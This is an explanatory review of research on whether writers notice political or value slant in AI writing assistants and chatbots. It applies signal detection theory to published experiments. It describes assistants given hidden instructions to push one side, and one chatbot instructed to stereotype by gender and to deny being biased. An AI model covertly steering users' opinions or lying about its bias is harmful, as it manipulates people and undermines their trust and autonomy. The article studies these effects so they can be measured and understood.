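# Can People Detect Value Slant in Work They Produced with AI?

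## What slant is and what it means to notice it

AI writing assistants suggest words, sentences or whole paragraphs to a person who is writing. Most run on large language models, which produce text by predicting likely continuations, and they appear in email clients, word processors and chat windows. When people's values differ on a subject, the suggestions can favor one answer, and the writer may not notice.

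Suppose a teacher is using an AI writing assistant to answer the question "Should schools keep standardized testing?" Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that researchers have used this topic in an experiment. When she pauses after her first sentence, the assistant suggests that tests let colleges compare applicants from very different schools. She accepts half of the suggestion and keeps typing. At her next pause, it suggests that tests expose schools that neglect their poorer pupils, and later that grades would inflate without tests. Each suggestion is defensible, but they all leave out the weeks of teaching that go into test practice and the link between scores and family income.

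The assistant in this case has a slant, meaning that it consistently tilts toward one side of a question on which people's values differ. The tilt must be consistent because even a balanced assistant will argue for testing now and then. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) similarly define issue bias, a close relative of slant, as "a consistent tendency to express a particular stance". To establish such a tendency, they sent each model a thousand differently worded writing requests per issue and collected five responses to each, whereas the teacher has perhaps six suggestions to judge from.

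The restriction to contested questions also matters because, as the same paper points out, hardly anyone wants an assistant to be even-handed about racism or domestic violence. Calling a text slanted only describes which way it leans and leaves open whether that is objectionable.

### Four forms of slant

Research on news bias has many overlapping terms for slant. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into a single scheme, and four of its forms of bias apply easily to AI suggestions.

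The most obvious form of slant is an open claim, such as "Standardized tests are the fairest measure we have." *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) notes that in an election, a chatbot might go as far as recommending a party or calling a policy good or bad.

Slant can also lie in the choice of topics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to play a mayor dividing spare money among public safety, schools, veterans and welfare, with advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The three versions did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, but the conservative one focused on safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one focused on equity and vulnerable residents. An assistant that always brings testing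 back to accountability also slants the work through its choice of topic.

Wording can also slant a text. "Objective assessment" and "high-stakes exams" can refer to the same test. Verbs can add slant too, but less visibly. Spinde and colleagues describe how some verbs present a statement as true while hedges cast doubt on it, so "research confirms" and "critics claim" mark one argument as true and the other as doubtful before the reader has weighed them.

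When an assistant omits an argument, nothing on the screen is there to object to, and the teacher would have to think of the argument herself to notice that it was missing. Assistants can also omit things in a way that newspapers don't. Bruinsma and colleagues describe how a model may write a policy discussion on an issue but refuse to write a short persuasive post about it. Of the four, open claims are probably the easiest to notice and omissions the hardest.

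### Where it comes from

Slant is sometimes deliberate. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built an assistant that argued either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. They set the side with instructions that participants did not see. The first came before the participant's text. They added a second just before the participant's latest sentence, because the model tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side.

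Slant can also appear without such an instruction. Röttger and colleagues gave eight models neutrally worded requests on 212 issues in late 2024. On at least 70% of the issues, each model took a single stance in at least half its responses. On 111 issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's responses took the same side, for or against. Bruinsma and colleagues gave Swedish-language writing tasks to six models from 2025 and 2026 and found that ChatGPT more often produced neutral or ambivalent text, while Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. No model clearly favored a party, and the lean depended on the issue and the task. Possible causes include the training text, later rounds of training (some of which use user feedback), safety policies and the operator's standing instructions.

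A writer cannot tell from the form a slant takes whether anyone intended it, a point *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) makes about bias in news. Even an assistant that seems neutral has to put forward some framings, examples and arguments and leave out others, as Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reactive Writers*.

### Three questions inside "did you notice?"

If someone asks the teacher afterwards whether she noticed any bias, her answer could be about whether the AI's suggestions were slanted, whether her final text is slanted, or whether her own view of testing changed.

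The assistant's suggestions can easily differ in slant from the finished text. In the social media experiment, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the side the researchers had chosen, but participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. A writer can notice that the suggestions favor one side even if she rejects them all, and she may believe, rightly or wrongly, that they haven't slanted her own draft.

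Jakesch and colleagues kept the questions mostly separate. They asked participants whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", asked separately whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", and had 500 outside judges evaluate the posts. But "reasonable and balanced" combines two judgments. Someone who already thinks well of social media could agree with the statement because the suggestions seem reasonable, even if they are one-sided.

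The question about one's own view is harder to score than the other two. Experimenters set the tilt of the suggestions, so they know whether a participant's answer about it is right. But to know whether her opinion moved, the teacher would need to know what she would now think had she written alone, and nobody can observe that for a single person. Experiments can only estimate an average shift, by comparing people who had the assistant with people who did not. Asking people to recall their earlier views doesn't solve this, because when Jakesch and colleagues did so after the task, they found that the assistant had shifted those recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation.

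Noticing slant also does not necessarily mean resisting it. In the budget experiment, and in a companion task about unfamiliar policies, participants who called the chatbot biased shifted about as much as those who did not. The researchers warn that the comparison had limited statistical power and that they could not randomize who noticed the bias. Still, the result is a reason to distinguish noticing slant from awareness of influence, which means knowing that the suggestions changed what one wrote or thinks.

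### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose half the people who used a slanted assistant say it was biased. That figure depends both on how well they can tell a slanted assistant from a balanced one and on how readily they call any assistant biased. Someone who distrusts AI companies may call every assistant biased, while someone unsure what counts as bias may say so only when the slant is obvious.

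Signal detection theory separates the two. Using it requires answers to the same question from people who used a slanted assistant and people who used a balanced one. The hit rate, H, is the share of slanted cases that people call slanted, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of balanced cases that people call slanted.

The theory assumes that each writer forms an impression of how one-sided the suggestions were. A balanced assistant will sometimes offer three arguments in a row for the same side, and a slanted one will sometimes make points that seem fair to the writer, so the impressions the two assistants leave overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, with the slanted assistant's curve centred on a more one-sided impression. Writers say "slanted" when their impression passes a threshold.

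The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Put the centre of the balanced curve at zero. The false-alarm rate then places the threshold at −z(F), and the hit rate places the same threshold a distance z(H) below the centre of the slanted curve. The distance between the two centres follows:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is sensitivity. At zero, people call balanced assistants slanted exactly as often as slanted ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres:

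c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A positive c means that people want a good deal of evidence before they say "slanted"; a negative c means they say it readily.

In vision research, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) studied how people overlook an unexpected object while busy with another task, in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. In one experiment, 71% of people shown the object said they noticed something unusual, as did 7.2% of those shown no object. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 and a criterion (c) of 0.45, which means people were cautious about saying they had noticed something. In another experiment, people who said they had noticed nothing still picked the correct side of the screen 63.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who answer "no" to "did you notice?" can therefore still have some sensitivity to what was there.

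The figures in the next table are invented, and apply the formulas to three groups of writers.

| Group (invented) | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.39 |

Group B is no better than group A at telling the assistants apart, although twice as many of its members "notice bias". They are more likely to call any assistant biased, including a balanced one. Group C's hit rate is only ten points above B's, but its sensitivity is more than three times as high.

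The percentage of people who noticed bias cannot alone show how well people detect it. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe the same problem in research on sustained attention, where a falling detection rate may mean that people are seeing less or that they have become more reluctant to respond.

The budget experiment has this gap. Of the participants who used a liberal or conservative chatbot, 54% said it was likely or definitely biased. The control group answered the same question, but the paper does not report how many of them said the same. If 20% did, d′ would be about 0.94, and if 54% did, it would be zero. Participants were also asked whether the models were biased "in any way", so someone who mistook the conservative chatbot for a liberal one would have counted as correct.

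In these writing experiments, d′ can describe only the group, because each participant worked with just one kind of assistant. Nartker and colleagues faced the same restriction and pooled everyone's single answers into what they call a "super subject". A pooled d′ of 0.36 might arise because everyone noticed the slant faintly, or because a few people noticed it clearly while many others guessed.

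### Slanted compared with what?

All of this assumes that someone can sort the cases into slanted and balanced. The neutral chatbot in Fisher, Feng and colleagues' study shows why that is difficult. It declined to take a position on 76% of the items in a standard political questionnaire. Yet after talking to it, both Democrats and Republicans moved in the liberal direction on two obscure topics, apartment zoning and a wildlife-trafficking law. The researchers suggest this could happen without slant, since a conservative who learns that the wildlife law carries criminal penalties may simply like the law. It is therefore unclear whether a control participant who called that chatbot biased would be raising a false alarm.

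*From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) notes that news researchers commonly treat bias as a departure from neutrality. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no neutral point exists, because the middle of the spectrum is itself a political position and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. In a debate about school testing, for example, "keep the tests but give them less weight" is a policy with its own supporters and opponents, and saying nothing favours whatever schools do now. The paper concludes that neutrality comes in degrees and can only be approximated. Anyone who measures slant therefore has to choose an approximation of neutrality to measure it against.

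One possible baseline for measuring slant is the writer's own unaided text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain write political paragraphs alone and then edit AI versions. Readers who did not know which was which rated both. Comparing the two isolates what the assistant changed, but it doesn't show whether the result is fair, because a fiercely partisan essay that the assistant leaves alone would show no tilt. The comparison can also pick up changes other than a lean to one side. The AI versions made writers look more extreme, and if that happens to writers on opposite sides, the shifts could cancel out and leave no average tilt.

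A control group that writes without help provides the same comparison at the group level. In the social media experiment, unaided writers criticized social media in 38% of their sentences and praised it in 28%. Relative to that baseline, an assistant that led people to criticize and praise equally often would have tilted their writing in favour of social media.

A balanced set of arguments is the obvious alternative, and it suits the testing case well because anyone can list what the suggestions left out. However, someone has to write that set. Fisher, Appel and colleagues discuss presenting every reasonable viewpoint as one approximation to neutrality, but they concede that people disagree over what is reasonable and that equal space can give a weak view too much credibility. Counting arguments also ignores how strong they are.

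The third candidate relies on the judgement of raters with mixed politics. The mix is needed because members of opposing groups each rate the same article as biased against their own side. Psychologists call this the hostile media phenomenon, and Spinde and colleagues include it in their taxonomy. Averaging across the groups may cancel some of this effect, but the result then depends on who is in the pool, and a panel split evenly over which side the article favours can produce the same average as one that sees no slant.

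Of the three standards, the unaided text seems the best guide to how an assistant changed a piece of writing, and mixed raters the best guide to how the public will see it. A paragraph can be slanted by one of these standards but not the other, in which case the same "yes, it was slanted" counts as a hit by one and a false alarm by the other. Jakesch and colleagues largely avoided this problem by making their assistant so one-sided that it would count as slanted by any of the three. Their participants therefore faced a blatant slant, and a milder one is presumably harder to notice.

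## How often writers notice a slanted assistant

Most writers do not report even a blatant slant. After participants in the social media experiment finished writing, Jakesch and colleagues asked those who had used an assistant whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those whose opinion matched the assistant's slant said no. Among those whose opinion it contradicted, 30% said no and more than half said the suggestions were balanced.

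Of the 1,506 participants, 507 wrote unaided and the rest had an assistant that favoured one side on whether social media is good for society. Each participant wrote at least five sentences in reply to a post on a mock Reddit page. Those with an assistant saw a suggestion appear letter by letter about a second and a half after they paused, and could accept it word by word. 500 outside judges then labelled the 9,223 sentences in the finished posts, and when two judges labelled the same sentence they agreed 84% of the time. By their labels, participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the side it favoured. Most participants with an assistant did not call its suggestions unbalanced.

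Several of the same researchers then tried more divisive subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The first, with 1,485 people, is the standardized testing experiment. Dolan (2026) describes its three groups in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. One wrote without help. Another received autocomplete phrases of about 24 words, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. The third had no autocomplete but first read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing on a five-point scale, among unrelated questions that hid the study's purpose. People who had used the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than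 unaided writers. The list had a weaker effect, so the information in the arguments cannot explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their views and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who wrote with it moved toward its position, while unaided writers' views did not change.

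Roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Writers don't seem to have been warier of suggestions about the death penalty than of those about social media, even though Jakesch and colleagues had picked social media partly because few people hold entrenched views on it.

### Is "balanced" a sincere answer?

The difference between 10% and 30% could arise because people who agree with the suggestions find them reasonable and therefore call them balanced. It could also arise because people who disagree are more inclined to complain and would have called a fair assistant unbalanced too. Jakesch and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody in their experiment used a fair assistant.

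Writers who agree with the assistant also have trouble telling whether it is slanted or following their lead, because autocomplete is supposed to continue what the user has started. If a writer opens with praise for social media, both kinds of assistant would suggest much the same text. The researchers' model tended to follow the writer until they added their second hidden instruction. To tell the two apart, a writer would have to start a paragraph against her own view and see what the assistant suggested, and few people writing an opinion post have a reason to do that.

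The split by opinion is also less reliable than it looks, because Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their prior opinions only after the writing task. They worried that asking earlier would make people feel committed to their answers. But by then the assistant had already shifted what participants remembered believing, so some people in the "agreed" group may have started out undecided or opposed. If those people were also the least likely to notice a slant, prior agreement has a smaller effect than the difference between 10% and 30% suggests.

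Agreement cannot explain why more than half of the opponents called the suggestions balanced. The word "reasonable" may be part of the reason, because a person can find an argument competent without accepting it, and only 15% of opponents said that the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise. The suggestions themselves may be another part. Raters judged that 86% of full suggested sentences took the intended side, compared with 62% of suggestions that completed a sentence the participant had begun. They labelled another 19% of those completions as arguing both sides. Participants who often paused mid-sentence therefore saw a noticeably milder slant than the researchers had designed, so they were less mistaken in calling the suggestions balanced.

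People who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions than people who agreed with it, so they could presumably tell when a sentence said something they didn't believe. To call the assistant slanted, they also had to keep track of these sentences and attribute the pattern to the assistant, instead of treating each one as a poor guess about what they wanted to say.

### Partisan chatbots and the false-alarm rate

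People were better at noticing bias in the chatbots that advised them on a city budget. Fisher and colleagues asked whether the models had seemed biased, with answers from "definitely no" to "definitely yes" and no option for being unsure. Of the people who used a liberal or conservative chatbot, 54% noticed its bias, meaning they answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". Democrats and Republicans did so at the same rate.

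Unlike the autocomplete studies, this experiment had a neutral assistant for comparison. The paper's results don't include the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of neutral-chatbot users who called it biased, but it can be calculated from the appendix. The appendix counts participants as correct if they called a partisan chatbot biased or a neutral one unbiased, and 195 of the 299 participants were correct. Of those 195, 101 had used a partisan chatbot, so the other 94 must have used the neutral one. The remaining 17 of the 111 neutral users called it biased.

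| Chatbot | Called it biased | Called it unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative | 101 (54%) | 87 | 188 |
| Neutral | 17 (15%) | 94 | 111 |

A hit rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 15% give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. Sampling error could put it anywhere from roughly 0.8 to 1.5, but it is clearly above zero. Under the simplest version of signal detection theory, a person with that sensitivity who tried a partisan and a neutral chatbot side by side would pick out the partisan one almost four times in five. The criterion is about 0.46, so people were somewhat reluctant to say "biased". Some of the 17 people who called the neutral chatbot biased may have been right, because it moved people in both parties to the left on two of the topics.

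The researchers instructed each chatbot to answer as a "radical" partisan without ever mentioning its party or ideology, and they chose this wording partly because it hid the slant well. But a chatbot is easier to question than an autocomplete. In the budget task, 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion, and some argued with it when its answers conflicted with their views. A writer using autocomplete can only accept, change or ignore a suggestion, or ask for another.

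The studies' questions differ too much to show that people are much worse at spotting slant in autocomplete, which 10% to 30% noticed, than in a chatbot, where 54% did. Fisher and colleagues used the word "biased" and counted an answer of "likely" as noticing. Jakesch and colleagues never mentioned bias, and participants who had seen it had to reject a polite statement about the assistant. Suppose that 20% of the social media writers rejected that statement overall. If they were exactly as sensitive to slant as the chatbot users, between 2% and 3% would have rejected it for a balanced assistant, which is quite believable for a politely worded statement. If 20% would also have rejected it for a balanced assistant, their sensitivity would be zero. The published answers are compatible with both possibilities.

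Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment also can't be used to estimate how often writers would wrongly call an unslanted autocomplete slanted, because its comparison groups either wrote unaided or read the assistant's one-sided arguments as a list.

False alarms occur with ordinary writing tools. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), several participants reported "biased or sensitive suggestions" from two tools in which the researchers had seen no bias. The researchers suspected this was because the participants, many of whom worked in related fields, had heard a lot about AI bias in the news. They may be right, but their own impression is weak evidence that the tools were unbiased, and a suggestion can be sensitive without being slanted. If concern about AI bias has grown since then, any rise in the share of people who report noticing it may partly reflect a greater readiness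 to report it.

### A slant that one user cannot see

Users sometimes have almost no chance of noticing a slant, because it is visible only by comparing cases. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) gave 123 university students the biography of a recent graduate and asked them to write the graduate a career plan. The biographies were identical except that half had a man's name and half a woman's. Forty students worked without AI and 41 used a neutral chatbot. The other 42 used a chatbot with hidden instructions to treat men as natural leaders and women as naturally supportive, which is a gender stereotype rather than a policy position.

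The chatbot's bias carried over into the students' plans. With the biased chatbot, 71% recommended an occupation that matched the stereotype for the person's sex, compared with 39% with the neutral chatbot and 45% without AI. The researchers also counted "agentic" sentences, which present a person as independent or achieving. The share of these sentences was higher in plans for men than in plans for women, by 24 percentage points with the biased chatbot, 3 points with the neutral chatbot and 12 points without AI. Nearly all of the change came from a loss of agentic language in plans for women, while plans for men stayed about the same.

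No student in either AI group reported anything unusual about the suggestions. Because one group had a neutral assistant, this gives both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and both are zero. But the question was an optional free-text box at the end of a survey, and a student who left it blank may have noticed nothing, noticed something and thought it normal, or just wanted to finish the survey. With no positive answers from either group, the results cannot show whether people can tell the assistants apart.

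A better explanation for the students' silence is that each wrote about only one person. A student with a woman's biography might see the chatbot recommend social work, which was sensible because every biography included volunteering or helping others. To notice the bias, the student would have had to see what the chatbot recommended for the same biography with a man's name. Asking the chatbot would not have helped either, because it had hidden instructions to deny being biased. A teacher who wrote thirty references with such an assistant might start to see the pattern if she compared the letters for boys with the letters for girls.

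### When researchers ask

Jakesch and colleagues asked about balance after the writing task and a survey of opinions about social media. Fisher and colleagues asked at the very end, after participants had discussed two unfamiliar policies and a budget with the chatbot. A writer who noticed a slanted suggestion might have forgotten it by then, or decided that it didn't matter. Late questions can therefore understate how much people noticed at the time.

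Asking people whether a chatbot was biased "in any way" can also overstate how often they noticed a slant, because the question gives them an idea they may not have had, and they can look back over the conversation and find something that fits. Jakesch and colleagues came closer to an unprompted measure when they asked participants what they thought the study was about. Only about 14% mentioned that it might concern the assistant's effect on people's opinions. Most thought it concerned views of social media or how people use writing assistants. This measure is imperfect, since a person could notice a slant without guessing that the study was about it.

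Forgetting is probably not the main reason writers fail to report an assistant's slant. Bhat and colleagues interviewed writers immediately after a similar task, while replaying their sessions on screen, and those writers had not noticed the assistant's influence. The study had only 19 writers and concerned influence rather than slant, but the replay showed them every suggestion again. A better test would interrupt some writers halfway through to ask them, ask others at the end, and do the same with users of a balanced assistant. If the writers asked halfway through were no better at telling the two assistants apart than those asked at the end, forgetting could not be the explanation.

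### Denying influence

People are even less likely to say that an assistant changed them. In the social media experiment, about 34% of the participants who agreed with the assistant said it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed with it. Dolan writes that most participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments denied any influence.

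Denials of influence are harder to disprove than answers to the question about balance. A shift of half a point on a five-point scale could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a quarter of the participants moved two points and the rest did not move, in which case three-quarters could truthfully deny being influenced. In the social media survey, 35% of unaided writers said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. One participant in ten changing sides would account for the whole difference, and more than one in ten acknowledged some influence. These averages show that some people were influenced, but not that most were influenced without knowing it. The people who acknowledged influence may not have been the ones whose views changed.

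People who accepted no suggestions have the best grounds for denying that the assistant influenced them, but their denials may still be wrong. In the testing experiment, about 30% of those who had the autocomplete accepted nothing, and as a group their opinions still shifted toward the assistant's position. They were not a random sample. Among the social media writers, those who disagreed with the assistant's position accepted the least. If the same was true in the testing experiment, this group would have leaned against testing from the start, and comparing them with unaided writers would understate how far their opinions moved.

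The students with the career plans were much more willing to admit influence. On a scale where 3 means "moderately" and 4 means "quite a bit", users of the biased chatbot rated its influence on the recommended career at 3.5 on average, and users of the neutral chatbot rated it at 3.7. For influence on their writing, the averages were 3.9 and 4.1. Hossain and colleagues take the lower ratings in the biased group as a sign that students absorbed the stereotypes unawares. But the differences are small enough to be chance, and equal ratings could be accurate. The students rated how much the AI had influenced the plan, and a neutral chatbot can influence a plan as much as a biased one. They knew they had relied on help, but the researchers didn't ask whether that help had pushed them in a particular direction.

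*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison through an experiment on perception. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots was drifting to the right. They worked with three algorithms, one at a time. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made large random errors. Participants gave their own estimate each time before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it. Their estimates still shifted upward when they worked with the biased algorithm, and became more accurate when they worked with the correct one. These two effects were equally large on the study's standardized measures. But participants rated the correct algorithm's influence on them clearly higher than the biased one's, which they rated about the same as the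 random one's.

Participants may have rated the correct algorithm as more influential because they understood "influenced" to mean how far they had chosen to rely on it. Even so, they missed the incorrect algorithm's effect, which was just as large and which they had not chosen. They also had an advantage over most writers, since they had used an accurate algorithm and could compare the two. The social media writers were likewise more likely to report the assistant's influence when they agreed with it. In both experiments, people seem to have reported influence from advice they thought well of. If so, a user who dislikes an assistant's politics would be especially likely to believe that it had no effect on her.

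### Noticing, knowing and being warned

Low detection rates would matter more if noticing a slant protected people from it. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that it did, but their test had limited statistical power and could also miss a protective effect because of how it was set up. They scored changes of opinion as positive when people moved to the right and negative when people moved to the left, then added a single term to the regression for having detected the bias. If detection halved everyone's shift, users who detected the liberal chatbot's bias would move less to the left, which would push the detection term up. Users who detected the conservative chatbot's bias would move less to the right, which would push the term down. The two effects could cancel out and leave a result near zero. The analysis would have needed a separate detection term for each chatbot to find protection,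 so the result is weak evidence that noticing a slant fails to protect people.

The same problem affects the paper's more hopeful finding, that people who know more about AI are harder to sway. This finding rests mainly on Democrats discussing conservative causes. Those who rated their knowledge of AI above average moved further left than other Democrats. The regression applies that difference to all three chatbots, which would mean more resistance to the conservative chatbot but more agreement with the liberal one. Of the paper's twelve tests of AI knowledge, three were significant at the 10% level, including one at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one result at the 10% level. The tests also relied on participants' ratings of their own knowledge. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education as a possible remedy, but they call these results "hypothesis-generating", which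 seems about right.

Warnings allow a stronger test because researchers can randomly assign them. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others right after. They expected the warning to help because similar messages had worked against misinformation, but neither message reduced the shift in attitudes.

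Press accounts differ on what the warning was. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American's reporter describes it as a warning about misinformation. Naaman and Williams-Ceci both describe it as a warning about bias. This matters because a writer looking for errors will find none in an argument that is true but one-sided. If the researchers' own description is right, people were still swayed after being told about the bias that most of them don't notice on their own. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that telling people about the task in advance did not help either.

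A warning may still change how people write, even if it doesn't stop their attitudes from shifting. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that writers who had read an overview of an AI's possible values relied less on its suggestions and produced more varied and distinctive texts. This need not contradict the other result, because the overview described particular values, which gives writers more to look for than the word "biased" does, and the study measured how much AI text people used, not whether their attitudes changed. Taking fewer suggestions would keep some of the slant out of an essay, but in the testing experiment, opinions shifted even among people who had taken none.

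## How suggestions enter a text while the writer feels in control

A suggestion can affect an essay even if the writer rejects it, because she has to stop thinking about her next point to read it. Bhat and colleagues studied how an assistant's ideas get into a text, using logs of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment and their own replay interviews with 19 people who had used a similar assistant. In the process they found, which they call "reactive writing", a suggestion interrupts the writer's search for ideas, she decides whether she agrees with it, and she then adapts what she has accepted until it sounds like her.

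### From "what do I think?" to "do I agree?"

People who write without autocomplete use their pauses to think of what to say next. With autocomplete, a suggestion often appears before the writer has thought of anything. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Another tried to type too fast for suggestions to appear.

The logs show that suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds of an average session of about 250 seconds. Based on when people who wrote unaided paused, the researchers estimated that suggestions would have been visible to them for only 72 seconds. Having an assistant therefore seems to have added about 40 seconds of pausing. Participants took 31% of their text from the assistant on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, so reading and judging suggestions probably used up most of the time they saved on typing.

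Participants found judging a sentence easier than composing one, and they didn't judge very strictly. Most accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some accepted one as long as it didn't contradict what they planned to say. Good prose also made suggestions easier to accept. One participant thought the sentences sounded like the work of someone who had researched the subject, and two came to trust the assistant enough to press Tab without reading to the end. That assistant ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and current assistants write much better.

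People accepted suggestions and then edited them to make them their own. One participant accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" but deleted "overall" because they were unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. They also added personal experiences to explain other sentences from the assistant. Another participant described the edited text as "the same ideas, but just written differently."

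Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic. Two participants who disagreed with the suggestions they saw wrote rebuttals, which kept them on the assistant's subject. This helps explain how an assistant can influence an essay that contains none of its words. It doesn't explain why people in the testing experiment who accepted no suggestions still moved toward the assistant's opinion, since writing rebuttals should have moved them away from it.

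### Why the agreement test lets slant through

Asking "do I agree?" is a reasonable way to check a single sentence but a poor way to check a selection of sentences. Suppose the teacher from the testing example believes ten things about standardized tests. Five favour the tests: they let colleges compare applicants, expose neglectful schools, limit grade inflation, show parents when a child has fallen behind, and cost little. The other five count against them: preparation takes weeks, scores follow family income, and the tests make children anxious, take time from art and music, and measure only one morning's work.

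She has room for six points. If she wrote alone and all ten reasons came to mind equally easily, she would use three from each side on average. Instead, an assistant suggests the five reasons in favour, one after another. She agrees with each and accepts it, then adds one reason against. Her essay now gives five reasons for tests and one against, although she believes every sentence in it and her own beliefs are evenly split.

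She agrees with all ten reasons, so she would accept any mixture of them the assistant offered, balanced or slanted. If she judges suggestions only by whether she agrees with them, she cannot detect slant. To notice it, she would have to ask what is missing, which requires having the other five reasons in mind. She knows them, but she would normally have thought of them during the pauses that the suggestions filled.

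The test works better for people who disagree with the assistant, because the suggestions they reject mostly lean the same way. It works worst for people who see both sides. They accept suggestions as readily as a supporter would, but a one-sided essay misrepresents their views, though it may represent a supporter's quite well.

Mixed views seem to have been common in the social media experiment. Unaided writers argued in about 28% of their sentences that social media is both good and bad, and they tended to open with two positive sentences before turning critical. In the groups with an assistant, the writing leaned toward the assistant's position from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues take this as evidence against ordinary persuasion, which they would expect to build gradually. Selecting from the assistant's suggestions would produce an immediate lean, because the suggestions are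 one-sided from the start.

Laziness explains part of the assistant's influence, but probably not all of it. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad for society) to 1 (it is good). The assistant shifted the average by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and still by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants set their own pace, so the slower writers may simply have held firmer views.

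### What people wrote about

If selection works this way, people should write more about the topics the assistant suggests. Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness, privacy and global connectivity. When a participant had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. In only the words that participants had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

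Those figures multiply the odds that a writer raises a topic, not the probability. If 20% of writers would have raised a topic without a suggestion, multiplying the odds by 3.97 raises that share to about 50%, and multiplying by 1.65 raises it to about 29%. Each suggestion on a topic was also associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the finished essay, about two of which the writer had typed.

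These figures can't show how much the suggestions affected what people wrote. Someone who starts a sentence about teenagers addicted to their phones will get suggestions about addiction, and would have written about addiction anyway. The same problem affects the closest fit in the paper, where a topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the text. People and language models also both tend to mention some topics, such as addiction, when writing about social media.

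The comparison between groups is more convincing, because Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connectivity and about friends and family. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics than unaided writers. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about, but it is less certain how much they changed the words people typed themselves. A fairer test would compare the self-typed words of people given the positive assistant with those of people given the critical one.

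### Why the writer feels in control

Nearly everyone Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in charge of the writing, reasoning that they could reject a suggestion, change it, or delete it later. One participant, who had drifted away from a neutral position and was fine with that, said, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Another denied any influence "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions."

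Both were right about the control they had. A writer can keep or delete the suggestions she sees, but she doesn't choose which ones she sees, and she has the same control whether the assistant is slanted or balanced. Having it reassures her whether or not she deletes anything. She can tell herself that she kept a sentence because she agreed with it, and each rejection seems to prove her independence, even if she rejected the sentence for being clumsy.

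Other studies of co-writing find the same grounds for feeling in control:

- A participant in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) was "obviously still in control" because of having deleted a few sentences. Others felt in control because they could follow their usual writing process.
- In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people mentioned that the suggestions were relevant to what they had already written. Seven put their own contribution at roughly 75% to 85%, including one who said the tool had helped to formulate most of the words.
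- *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends letting writers ask for suggestions instead of pushing them, since this can preserve a sense of agency "even when suggestions are easy to adopt."
- *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a finding by Wasi and colleagues that people felt more in control and more accountable when they edited suggestions or chose among them.

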